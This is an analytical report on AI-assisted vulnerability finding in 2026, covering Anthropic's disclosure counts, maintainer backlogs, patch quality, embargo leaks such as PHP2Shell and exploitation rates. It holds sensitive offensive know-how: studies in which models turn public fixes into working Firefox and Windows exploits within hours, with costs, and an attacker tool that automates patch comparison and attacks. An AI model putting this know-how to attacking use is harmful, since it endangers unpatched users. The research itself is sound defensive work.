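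Cloudflare is one of the few partners with figures of its own. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, in its most critical systems. That share of serious flaws, a fifth, is close to the quarter found in the survey. Anthropic also said that Cloudflare's team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but gave no number for it. Like Cloudflare's assessment, the 0.81% false-positive rate in OpenAI's Defense Factory comes from a company judging its own software.

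### Whether other models find as much

Schneier's claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities no better than other models has some support. Forescout, a security company, tested 50 models, including commercial, open-source and underground ones. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that all of them completed its basic vulnerability research tasks and half could write working exploits on their own. A year earlier, 55% had failed the research tasks and 93% the exploit tasks. Forescout also used public models and an open-source framework for running them to find four zero-days in OpenNDS, a network access program, including one in code that its own researchers had already analysed by hand. DeepSeek 3.2, an open-source model, completed all the basic tasks for less than $0.70.

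Models that all pass a basic task may still differ greatly on harder ones. Rik Ferguson of Forescout conceded that public models might not match Mythos in scale, speed and quality.

Most of the benchmarks Anthropic cites test models' ability to attack software. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview did much better than Claude Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, in which models try to reproduce known flaws. Mythos Preview also came first on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure how well models develop exploits. Academics released both, with support from Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* shows a similar gap on a graded test in which only Mythos Preview gained full control of the target system.

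These results are strong evidence that Mythos Preview was better at exploiting flaws, but weaker evidence that it was better at finding them. Every case in a benchmark of known flaws contains a flaw, so the benchmark doesn't measure how many false reports a model would produce on sound code, and those reports take up maintainers' time. The model may also have read about the flaws during training. People had already found all of these flaws, so a high score doesn't show that a model can find the ones people miss.

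Mozilla's searches for flaws in its Firefox browser offer a more realistic comparison. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's engineers judged these flaws worth fixing, and the earlier search had presumably removed some of the easy ones. But this was not a controlled experiment, and Mozilla may have put more time and computing into the second search.

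Schneier's flat denial therefore looks wrong, at least for Firefox. Anthropic also claimed less than its publicity suggested. It wrote in the same update that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Mythos Preview was probably better at finding flaws than the public models of last spring, but nobody has published a measurement of how much better under equal conditions.

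### What would settle the question

To test the quality of its findings, Anthropic could have reviewers it does not pay judge a random sample of all its candidates, including those the model rated low, without seeing the model's ratings. It could also publish how many of the findings confirmed by the firms maintainers classed as fixed, already known, ordinary bugs, or not a problem. These totals would reveal no unfixed flaws. The ledger already helps with severity, because each sealed entry preserves the ratings from when Anthropic committed to it, so the company can't quietly lower them later.

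Comparing models would require a trial in which several of them search the same code with the same budget and supporting software. Maintainers would then judge the pooled findings without knowing which model produced each one. The useful results would be the number of new vulnerabilities each model found and the hours people spent rejecting its mistaken reports.

A reader of Stenberg's post suggested an easier version of the test, running Mythos on a copy of cURL from before the other AI tools had searched it. Stenberg left that to someone else, since he mostly cares about improving cURL. The flaws in that copy are now public, so a recently trained model may already know about them. Code written after the model's training would make a fairer test.

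## Can repairs keep up with discoveries?

Repairs to open-source software have not kept up so far. By Anthropic's own counts, maintainers fixed an average of about 23 Anthropic-reported flaws a week between 22 May and 2 November 2026. Over the same period, Anthropic sent them about 150 new reports a week, and its models added about 640 possible flaws a week to the backlog awaiting human review. Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster, though they publish little about how many known flaws remain unfixed.

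### What the open-source counts measure

Anthropic's first public count dates from 22 May. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, copied it to a security mailing list the next day. The table compares the May count with the count of 2 November.

| Anthropic's count | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
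| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Both shares have risen, but the number of reported flaws without a patch has tripled.

Critics usually divide the number of released fixes by the number of candidate flaws. That share covers every step from a model flagging a possible flaw to the release of a fix, so it is the right one for judging how far Anthropic is from repairing what its models have found. It is a poor measure of maintainers' performance, because they had never seen 32,879 of the 37,966 candidates. Some candidates are also false or duplicates, so the share could not reach 100% however fast people worked.

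Dividing fixes by reports is fairer to maintainers, but some of those reports had arrived only days earlier, and nearly two-thirds (3,225) were sent without an outside check. Maintainers may also reasonably decide that a finding isn't a flaw, as cURL's team did with most of Mythos Preview's findings.

The 629 patches equal 17% of the 3,635 reports that maintainers had acknowledged by November, but some may not come from those reports, because Anthropic counts a patch whether or not the maintainers replied. A more useful figure is the 1,452 reports, over a quarter, that had received no reply.

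Another queue has built up at Anthropic. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of the reports to maintainers had come through them. Some of the rest were already known or not worth reporting, but Anthropic acknowledges holding back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated that the candidates would take about 2.4 years to reach maintainers at the pace of the first 60 days. At the average pace since then, those still unreported on 2 November would take more than four years. Many will fail the checks and never be reported, so the real wait should be shorter.

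Maintainers seem to have dealt with the worst flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%).

In May Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to timing. Most reports were still inside the 90-day window, and it expected many more patches soon. By 20 August the window had closed for all 1,596 reports sent before 22 May. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches on 8 September, so maintainers had fixed at most about a quarter of the flaws in that batch. Some of the other reports were probably duplicates, and 1,129 of the batch had gone out unchecked, but lack of time clearly wasn't the whole explanation. In November Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days on high and critical flaws that had already passed the deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to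 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Anthropic's estimate in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch presumably covered only flaws that had been patched.

### Undercounting and mismatched lists

Anthropic thinks it is undercounting patches. Maintainers often fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then depends on Claude to find the fix by scanning the project's code. Any such fix that Claude missed would not be counted. Of the 97 patches Anthropic knew of in May, 88 had a CVE record or a GitHub advisory.

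The count could also be too high, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched if a patch landed after it sent its report, even if the maintainers fixed the flaw because somebody else had reported it.

Garrity found larger discrepancies between the dashboard and the ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual findings. In June the ledger showed 27 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 88 published advisories. In September the ledger showed 202 patches and the dashboard 421. He also found that Anthropic's separate list of CVE records had 70 entries but the ledger had 82, and that its list of GitHub advisories had 49 but the ledger had 77. He suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it properly.

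By November the gap had widened to 629 fixes on the dashboard against 217 in the ledger. VulnCheck reported that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes in two months, which is true of the ledger, but the dashboard's total rose by 208 over the same period. Much of the difference is probably due to a delay. Garrity could sort the ledger's fixed flaws by project, which suggests that the ledger counts a fix only after Anthropic names the project. Anthropic does that only when the disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch. This delay cannot explain why lists that Anthropic published together disagreed about CVE records.

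Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and concluded that some of it was correct and some rested on a misreading. He noted that these lists omit fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own software. Garrity's search, which includes commits to the Linux kernel, had found 442 CVE records crediting Anthropic by 9 November, against the 230 on the dashboard. Some of those records may come from work outside the open-source programme, but his result is more consistent with the dashboard undercounting than exaggerating. The figure of 629 patches is therefore probably somewhat low, but even twice as many would be only a quarter of the reports.

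### Why maintainers fall behind

Volunteers do much of the triage, repair and release work in their spare time, and each patch has to work on every system their project supports. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

Duplicate reports add to the load. In *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports*, Kundu described complaints that Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, made in May. He considered the kernel's security mailing list unmanageable because different people were finding the same bugs with the same AI tools. Delays in reporting also cause duplicates. Garrity counted 18 findings in the September ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and in June he described an OpenSSL flaw that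 the security firm AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report arrived.

Good reports also take time to handle. Stenberg calls the reports cURL has received since about March "high quality chaos". When Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent the project 45 reports on 5 November, Stenberg entered them in the public tracker over several days to ease the load on his team. He found the texts too long, even for simple problems, and many of the bugs were theoretical ones that no user had ever run into. The team still had 41 real problems to deal with. Eleven remained on 18 November, and nobody had yet analysed another 23 ordinary bugs that came in the same email. cURL's team is experienced, and its lead developer works on the project full-time. A smaller project could spend months on such a batch.

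Each repair can also break something. Torvalds objected in May to developers who submitted minor fixes for old problems shortly before a release, when he wanted them to look for newly introduced faults. He wrote that a trivial fix has a low chance of causing trouble, but "low chance is still not zero chance". Hundreds of small fixes make it more likely that at least one will cause trouble, and each needs a reviewer.

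The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs with money from software companies, was built for a time when finding flaws was the hard part. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, about 80% for discoveries and 20% for repairs. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne paused new submissions because AI had upset the balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them. The pause may reduce the number of speculative reports, but it also stops the money for repairs. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, had taken part since 2016. In *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, Node.js said that as a volunteer project it had no budget to pay rewards itself. It still accepts and triages reports, so its volunteers have the same work, while researchers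 have less reason to be careful.

### Companies that repair their own code

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, nearly three times as many as all the open-source projects together had patched from Anthropic's reports by 22 May. It has since patched 81 high-severity flaws that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found, ITPro reported. Google fixed 1,072 bugs in Chrome in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. OpenAI wrote that it had reported three exploitable Chrome flaws that Google's developers fixed within days of introducing them.

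Anthropic reported in May that businesses using Claude Security, its scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks after its launch. That is about 700 a week, roughly thirty times the weekly rate for Anthropic's open-source reports since then. These customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, so early access to a stronger one cannot explain the difference. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were, how many customers took part or how many findings they did not fix.

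Anthropic also cited Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and Oracle as examples of faster repair. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

Anthropic attributes the gap to who may change the code. A company that scans its own software can give a finding to the engineer who wrote the faulty part, set a deadline, and pay people to meet it. The same company decides how serious the flaw is, approves the patch and schedules the release. When an outsider finds a flaw in an open-source library, the finder, a review firm and a maintainer may each check it in turn, and the finding can wait before every step. Nobody in that chain can order a volunteer to work on it immediately. OpenAI had patches for all 948 Linux flaws it found within ten days, but the main kernel code contained fixes for only 61 of them.

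Repairs are slower when a project lacks paid people with authority over the code. An open licence does not in itself cause this. Most of the code in Firefox and Chrome is public, but Mozilla and Google employ the people who maintain it and decide when to release it. Companies also lack this authority over the open-source libraries they use, so they usually wait for the maintainers to publish a fix.

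A company can fix five times as many flaws as before while its list of unfixed ones grows, so a large number of patches doesn't show that it is keeping up. Fewer than half of the Glasswing partners that answered Anthropic's survey even disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

### Remedies for the backlog

The most obvious remedy is to send a patch with the report. Anthropic has promised to do this where possible when its shorter deadlines start in January 2027, and it admits that those deadlines could put more pressure on maintainers. It also intends to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30. A patch can save maintainers some of the work of writing a fix, and an exploit can make the report quicker to check. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026)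 that a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer", because the engineer can verify it immediately. His experience was much better than Stenberg's, perhaps because more of the flaws in OpenSSL were serious enough to be worth the effort.

Paid engineers deal with more of the problem. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits checks the findings and works with maintainers on patches and tests, while HackerOne and the security firm Calif help with triage and disclosure. By 22 June the engineers had merged only dozens of patches, with many more still in private disclosure. That is a slow start for such a concentrated effort, although the engineers also left the projects reusable test suites and tools for removing duplicates. The larger difficulty is covering enough projects, since Anthropic alone has sent reports to 680. Trail of Bits committed its entire research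 organisation, but only for what OpenAI called an initial surge, and the trust that Valsorda considers essential takes longer to build.

Anthropic's partnership with Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project that funds open-source security, is meant to help maintainers process and triage reports, where they are short of people. Anthropic announced the partnership in May in a single sentence, without targets or results. It plans to spend its $35 million in credits on patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that others can copy, and making projects resistant to whole classes of attack. Unlike faster patching, the last of these could reduce the number of future reports. But credits don't pay maintainers' salaries. In *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, published in June, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said it expects efforts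 that only find and disclose flaws to fail if they ignore whether a project is healthy enough to respond. One sign of health it would check is whether the maintainers come from more than one organisation.

OSS Scanner lets maintainers control how many reports they get. Projects ask to join, can pause the reports, and face no mandatory 90-day deadline for findings that nobody has validated. Anthropic intends it for teams that already keep up with verified serious reports. In a trial on 48 projects, professional testers examined 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical and judged only one invalid, though 11 were duplicates. The service shortens Anthropic's queue by handing the checking to maintainers, which Garrity objects to. Stenberg joined willingly, but says he may reconsider if the findings stay as trivial as the first batch.

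cURL has also reduced the work it takes on. Its maintainers have gradually raised the threshold for calling something a low-severity vulnerability, so more findings become ordinary bugs that need no advisory. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains how outsiders can help with the rest. Each public report carries a label while the team is assessing it, and anyone may comment on whether it describes a vulnerability and how serious it is. If someone objects convincingly to a verdict, the team can reopen it. This could bring in many more helpers, provided that enough of them know the code.

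### Whether model-written patches are correct

Attaching patches to bug reports helps repairs keep up only if the patches are usually correct. A good patch stops the attack and its close variants, doesn't break anything else, and keeps working after later changes to the code. The low rollback rate in OpenAI's Defense Factory is encouraging, but OpenAI was judging patches to its own systems.

cURL's experience is the most useful outside evidence, and it is less flattering. Many of the scanner's 45 reports came with a suggested patch. A few patches were almost exactly what the team needed, according to Stenberg, but more often a person had to analyse the report and write the fix. One report had the problem backwards. It advised replacing cURL's correct code with a version that would have introduced the very flaw it warned about. The maintainers caught the mistake, but an automatic system that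 applied every suggested patch would have made cURL less safe. Stenberg did not say how many of the patches were usable, so his account doesn't give a success rate.

Anthropic's Claude Security requires a person to approve each AI-written patch. Review takes up the time that automation was supposed to save. A reader commenting on Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* quotes a headline about a kernel reviewer who gave up memory management duties because of the volume of poor AI-written patches.

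It is too early to know whether the patches will last. Glasswing began in April, so even its oldest repairs have been in use for less than eight months. Patches that come with a test are the most likely to last, because the test will fail if a later change brings the flaw back.

### A change in one part of Linux

Alexei Starovoitov maintains BPF, the subsystem that lets small, checked programs run inside the Linux kernel. He told Torvalds that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds relayed this on 8 November with a test version of Linux 7.4, writing that it "sounds lovely if true", that most other areas had not reached that point, and that the situation might be starting to improve. ITPro quoted the remark without mentioning that it concerned only BPF. Tom's Hardware described the fixes as AI-provided, but as Linuxiac pointed out, Torvalds did not say which patches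 came from AI.

Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* noted that the announcement contained no counts. It also suggested reasons why BPF might be ahead. Many of Starovoitov's fixes include tests, and developers have used AI for some time to review BPF changes before accepting them, so any bugs they catch then never become reports.

If Starovoitov is right, BPF's backlog is probably shrinking. But people who find a bug with AI increasingly send a fix without filing a report first, so fixes could outnumber reports while old reports remain unanswered. His remark still deserves some weight, because Torvalds had been complaining about AI reports only six months earlier, and BPF's maintainers have focused more on catching bugs early and testing repairs than on finding more bugs.

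### What would settle the question

The best evidence would come from tracking each month's reports separately. For the flaws it reported in June, for example, Anthropic could publish the number that maintainers had fixed, rejected, marked as duplicates or left unanswered after 30, 90 and 180 days. It could give separate figures for serious flaws and for reports that nobody had checked. Anthropic already keeps report and patch dates, and it could publish these totals without identifying any unfixed flaw. If the share of flaws still open after 90 days fell from month to month while the number of reports rose, repairs would be catching up.

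Companies would need to disclose how many confirmed flaws they have fixed, how many remain open, and for how long. Monthly counts of BPF reports opened and closed would be enough to test Starovoitov's claim.

Patch quality needs a separate check. Independent engineers could test a random sample of merged patches, some written by models and some by people, against variants of the original attack, without knowing which were which. After a year, they could check how many of those patches the maintainers had corrected or removed. They should also record the hours maintainers spent on each patch, because a model that writes correct fixes but doubles the review time would not shorten the queue.

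## Do repairs reach users before attackers use the flaws?

Attackers are known to have used about 1% of the flaws that AI tools had found by mid-2026, roughly the same share as for flaws in general. This figure doesn't show what happens to flaws whose fixes are public but not yet installed. In experiments published in June and October, models turned such fixes into working attacks within hours or days. Many users wait a week or more for an update, and owners of network equipment often wait longer.

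### How a fix points to the flaw

A patch shows where the mistake was, so anyone can compare the old and new versions and work out what could go wrong without the change. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports, citing Google's security researchers, that AI suits this work because a model working from a patch has much less to read than one searching a whole program for an unknown flaw. It mainly reads the two versions of the code and the maker's notes. Security researchers call a flaw that is public but patched on only some machines an N-day.

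A recent Linux flaw shows how long a repair can take to reach users. Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported a mistake in the kernel's network code that an attacker could exploit remotely without an account, and Claude wrote a working exploit for it. The repair changed four lines. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that the main stable kernels had the fix by mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection involved, and had already seen scanning that looked like a search for this flaw. Nobody had reported mass attacks by 6 November.

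Owners of network equipment, like owners of devices that contain wolfSSL, wait longer for repairs because the manufacturer first has to rebuild its firmware. The security firm Eclypsium examined 373 advisories from makers of such equipment between 15 October and 19 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall's Worst Bugs Aren't Even Its Vendor's Code* (2026), 38 of them fixed flaws that attackers were already using, and in 33 of those the flaw was in a bundled component.

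These delays mattered less when exploits were slow to write. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. The security company Mandiant analysed 25 N-days in 2020 and found that 16 took a month or more to exploit.

### Anthropic's test on old patches

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) measured how quickly Anthropic's models could do the same work. The researchers chose 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Each model received the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access.

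Each model first had to crash the engine as it was before the fix without crashing the fixed version, to prove that it had found the right flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 did this for 2 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview then built eight working exploits in roughly 12 hours, and Opus 4.8 built two. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour, and Firefox users would have waited another 18 days for the release containing that fix. Across all 18 flaws, the median wait between public fix and release was 19 days.

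Windows was a harder test because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the models had to compare compiled programs. All 21 flaws dated from after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview used 18 of them to crash the system within six hours, for about $2,200 in credits. With eight, it also turned an ordinary account into one with full control, which cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. No other model managed that. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices, and it forces a restart on day 11.

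Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. Administrators who use these ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore be delaying the wrong ones.

The study has some limits. The Firefox exploits worked on the engine alone, and a complete browser adds further barriers. The Windows exploits all needed an account on the machine. Anthropic also switched off its safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not have repeated the work as easily. The company has an interest in showing that a model it restricts is dangerous, though outsiders have since obtained a similar result with another developer's model.

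### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Epoch AI attacked the complete Firefox browser using GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported the results on 30 October in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They tested the six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model could use only what was public on the day of release, including fixes that Mozilla had already put in its public code but not yet shipped.

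GLM 5.3 had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it away without the visitor clicking anything. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in. The model had up to 48 hours per version and succeeded against all six. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the computing cost about $1,000 per version.

Epoch had by then spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. The $1,000 is therefore the cost of one more attack for someone who already has the equipment and knows how to direct the model. A newcomer would pay more, at least until someone shares a similar set-up.

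In the attacks on the most recent versions, GLM 5.3 also had to combine a flaw it had worked out from a public fix with a second, unpublished flaw, because Firefox's other protections would otherwise have stopped it. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. GLM 5.3 probably used the same unpublished flaw against several versions. If so, the six successes are less independent than they look and should now be harder to repeat. However, a model that can find unpublished flaws itself is more worrying than one that can only work from published fixes.

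Epoch also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. The researchers don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Anthropic had a smaller model in the same family, GLM-5.3-Flash, exploit Chrome for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model work. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model was given public information about two known flaws. Exploiting known flaws is easier than deducing a flaw from an unreleased fix, and users with an up-to-date browser would presumably have been protected.

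None of the companies through which Epoch ran GLM 5.3 blocked the work. Ament and colleagues had described it as a security exercise, but otherwise did what an attacker would do. They explicitly make no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence. Their experiment shows that the wait before a Firefox release was long enough for one downloadable model to do this work, but not how often real attackers have taken advantage of that wait.

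### Secrets that got out

In 2026, coordinated disclosure failed several times for widely used software. Linux distributions had no patches ready when Theori published the Copy Fail flaw, and The Decoder reported that within days Iranian attackers were using it to take over servers and flood other sites with traffic. The embargo on Dirty Frag, another Linux flaw, lasted only hours. No distribution had a patch when the details began to circulate, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

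The biggest scare came in October, over two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity and could let a stranger take over a web server. Researchers at the security firm Calif found them in August with the help of an AI model, but the PHP project had known about one of them since an audit in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the project's small team had repeatedly started and stopped work on a fix, partly because every option risked breaking other people's software and nobody knew of a way to use the flaw for a takeover.

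PHP planned to release the fixes on 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) summarises the PHP Foundation's account of what went wrong. On the afternoon of 20 October (all times are UTC), the two CVE numbers began to spread on forums and social media, without technical details. That evening PHP announced that it was moving the release forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October. Half an hour later, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies were already circulating. At 7:41 the next morning, more than six hours before the agreed time, the software supplier Chainguard published finished packages containing the fix, which let attackers study the repair before most users could install it.

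It did not take a malicious insider to make the flaws public early. One of the first people to post about them was a self-employed consultant unconnected to the companies involved. He later apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defended the early release, saying he had consulted several other researchers and notified the group immediately.

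At least one attacker may have known even earlier. Amazon found that somebody had tried the exploit on 17 October against one of its honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reported that Amazon doesn't know how that person got the information.

The damage was smaller than people had feared. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and the Australian government's cybersecurity site went offline as a precaution. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks and a handful of confirmed break-ins. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes the main break-in, in which attackers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw and took full control of 24 Palo Alto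 Networks firewalls in four countries. The page for managing the firewalls runs on PHP, though many owners don't think of a firewall as a PHP server. The count was still growing in late November, by which time attackers had also got through Check Point firewalls and erased servers behind them.

Calif's next big finding, a flaw in Java, leaked as well. Hackaday reported that Calif therefore published it ahead of schedule, on 17 November, and that Java's developers released fixes that afternoon.

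These cases have divided people over what to do about embargoes. Akamai, which sells protection for websites, argues in *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* that private warnings give security suppliers time to prepare, and that PHP2Shell went wrong because people with privileged knowledge raced to be first with the news. Madhavapeddy, the OCaml maintainer who found a flaw from a rough description of it, would answer that even well-behaved participants leak hints. Both have a point, but the PHP timetable mostly supports Madhavapeddy. Many people package PHP, and the first leak came from outside that group. Discipline would have prevented Chainguard's early release but probably not the attempt that Amazon recorded.

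### The record of attacks

Most flaws never appear in a recorded attack. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery were on VulnCheck's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. His latest count of flaws credited to Anthropic, which VulnCheck published on 9 November, covers 442 CVE records. Two of them are on the list, including the Ghost flaw that exposed databases to strangers.

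| Flaws counted | Number | Known to be exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found with AI, to July 2026 (Garrity) | 1,061 | 14 | 1.3% |
| Credited to Anthropic, to 9 November (VulnCheck) | 442 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Microsoft's in 2026, to October, on the US government's list (Hackaday) | Over 4,000 | 26 | About 0.6% |
| All CVE records of 2026, to mid-November, on the same list (Hackaday) | About 95,000 | About 200 | 0.2% |

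The rows can't be compared closely because the lists behind them differ. The list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is much shorter than VulnCheck's. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of them.

Garrity also found that the number of published CVE records rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, nearly the same as in 2024 and 2025. He concluded that the impact so far was "real but modest", and that giving defenders stronger models was more likely to help them than to help attackers.

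By his figures, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack, among flaws newly known to be exploited, fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Attackers had used 23% of these flaws on or before the day the CVE record appeared, down from 29% in 2025. Users who relied on the public records could not have patched those flaws in time.

Rapid7 (2026), a competing security company, described a much steeper change in the second quarter, with "newly exploited vulnerabilities" rising from 8% to 40%. That percentage can't be compared with Garrity's counts of individual flaws. Both companies sell help with deciding what to patch, so neither has much reason to understate the danger. That makes Garrity's calmer reading more persuasive.

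Attackers have also begun to automate the patch comparison. On 17 November, Google's threat researchers described a server left open to the internet. The software on it, which Google calls exploit_agent, used several language models to compare popular website programs before and after security fixes, write an attack, and launch it at sites that had not updated. No person had to approve any step. The server held data stolen from victims. According to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, a Google analyst said this was the first case Google had identified in which attackers used AI for the entire sequence. Google also described an August campaign in which attackers used language models to break into hundreds of organisations through PaperCut, a program for managing printers.

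### Why a low rate proves little

A count of known attacks leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been using a flaw in VMware vCenter, software that manages virtual machines, since at least early September. Its maker, Broadcom, released a fix more than two months later. A count made in October would have missed these attacks. Espionage groups have good reason to use a flaw sparingly, so the attacks missing from the lists are probably among the most serious.

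Some attacks are discovered only when somebody checks old logs. Forescout researchers did this for a flaw they had published in April in a device that connects industrial equipment to networks, and found that somebody had exploited the flaw against one of their honeypots two weeks before publication. The manufacturer had already released a patch, so the attacker may have learned of the flaw from it, according to ITPro's *Hackers are exploiting flaws faster than companies can disclose them*.

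Garrity's July count may also have come too early to include some attacks. Many of the AI-found flaws in it were only weeks old, and if the median exploited flaw takes 80 days to show up in an attack, half take longer. Garrity expects the totals for recent months to grow. Only two of the flaws credited to Anthropic had been exploited, so one more would raise the rate by half.

The count also mostly covers flaws that are already public. Most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to maintainers are unpatched and have no CVE record yet. If an attacker found one of these independently and used it quietly, it would probably not appear in Garrity's figures.

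If an early-access programme found dangerous flaws and users installed the fixes before anyone wrote an exploit, almost none of those flaws would appear on a list of exploited ones. The same would be true if the programme had found only trivial flaws that no attacker wanted. VulnCheck treats the two exploited flaws out of 442 as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It may be right, but the number would also be low if the flaws were dangerous and the fixes reached users in time.

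The share of flaws that attackers exploit also doesn't measure harm. Attackers can use a single flaw in a widely used product to break into hundreds of organisations, as they did in the PaperCut campaign, but it still counts as one flaw. When AI tools add thousands of minor flaws to the public records, the exploited share falls even if the number of victims stays the same.

### Faster releases and private fixes

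Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. For Firefox that is a large improvement on the median of 19 days in Anthropic's study, but attackers can still have enough time to use a flaw before the fix ships. Suppose an attacker needs 48 hours, and a fix enters the public code at a random point in the seven-day cycle and ships in the next release. The attacker then has enough time in five cases out of seven. If the attacker needs 12 hours, as in Epoch's fastest attempt, only fixes added in the last half-day before a release are safe. Many fixes also spend time in a test version first, a stage Epoch recommends shortening.

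More frequent releases are nevertheless spreading beyond browsers. In November, the team behind OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely, announced that it would stop saving up fixes. It had seen several cases in which one researcher found a security bug with AI tools and another then found the same bug independently, Hackaday reported.

Mozilla could also keep a security fix out of its public code until the release is ready. cURL does this for its worst flaws until 48 hours before release. This would have blocked Epoch's attacks as tested, because they started from unreleased fixes. However, fewer people could review and test the change, and a faulty browser fix can affect 200 million users. Anthropic's work on Windows also showed that a strong model can find a flaw by comparing the finished programs from before and after a fix. Keeping fixes private would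 therefore stop attackers from using them before release, but not between release and installation.

That second wait depends on automatic updates. Firefox downloads its fixes in the background, but users still have to restart the browser. Companies are slower because they test updates first, and there are now far more fixes to test. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October batch and nearly 1,100 in November's, compared with a monthly average of around 100 in 2025. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, has started letting paying customers install AI-written security patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. Those customers get the patches sooner but take on the risk of a bad one.

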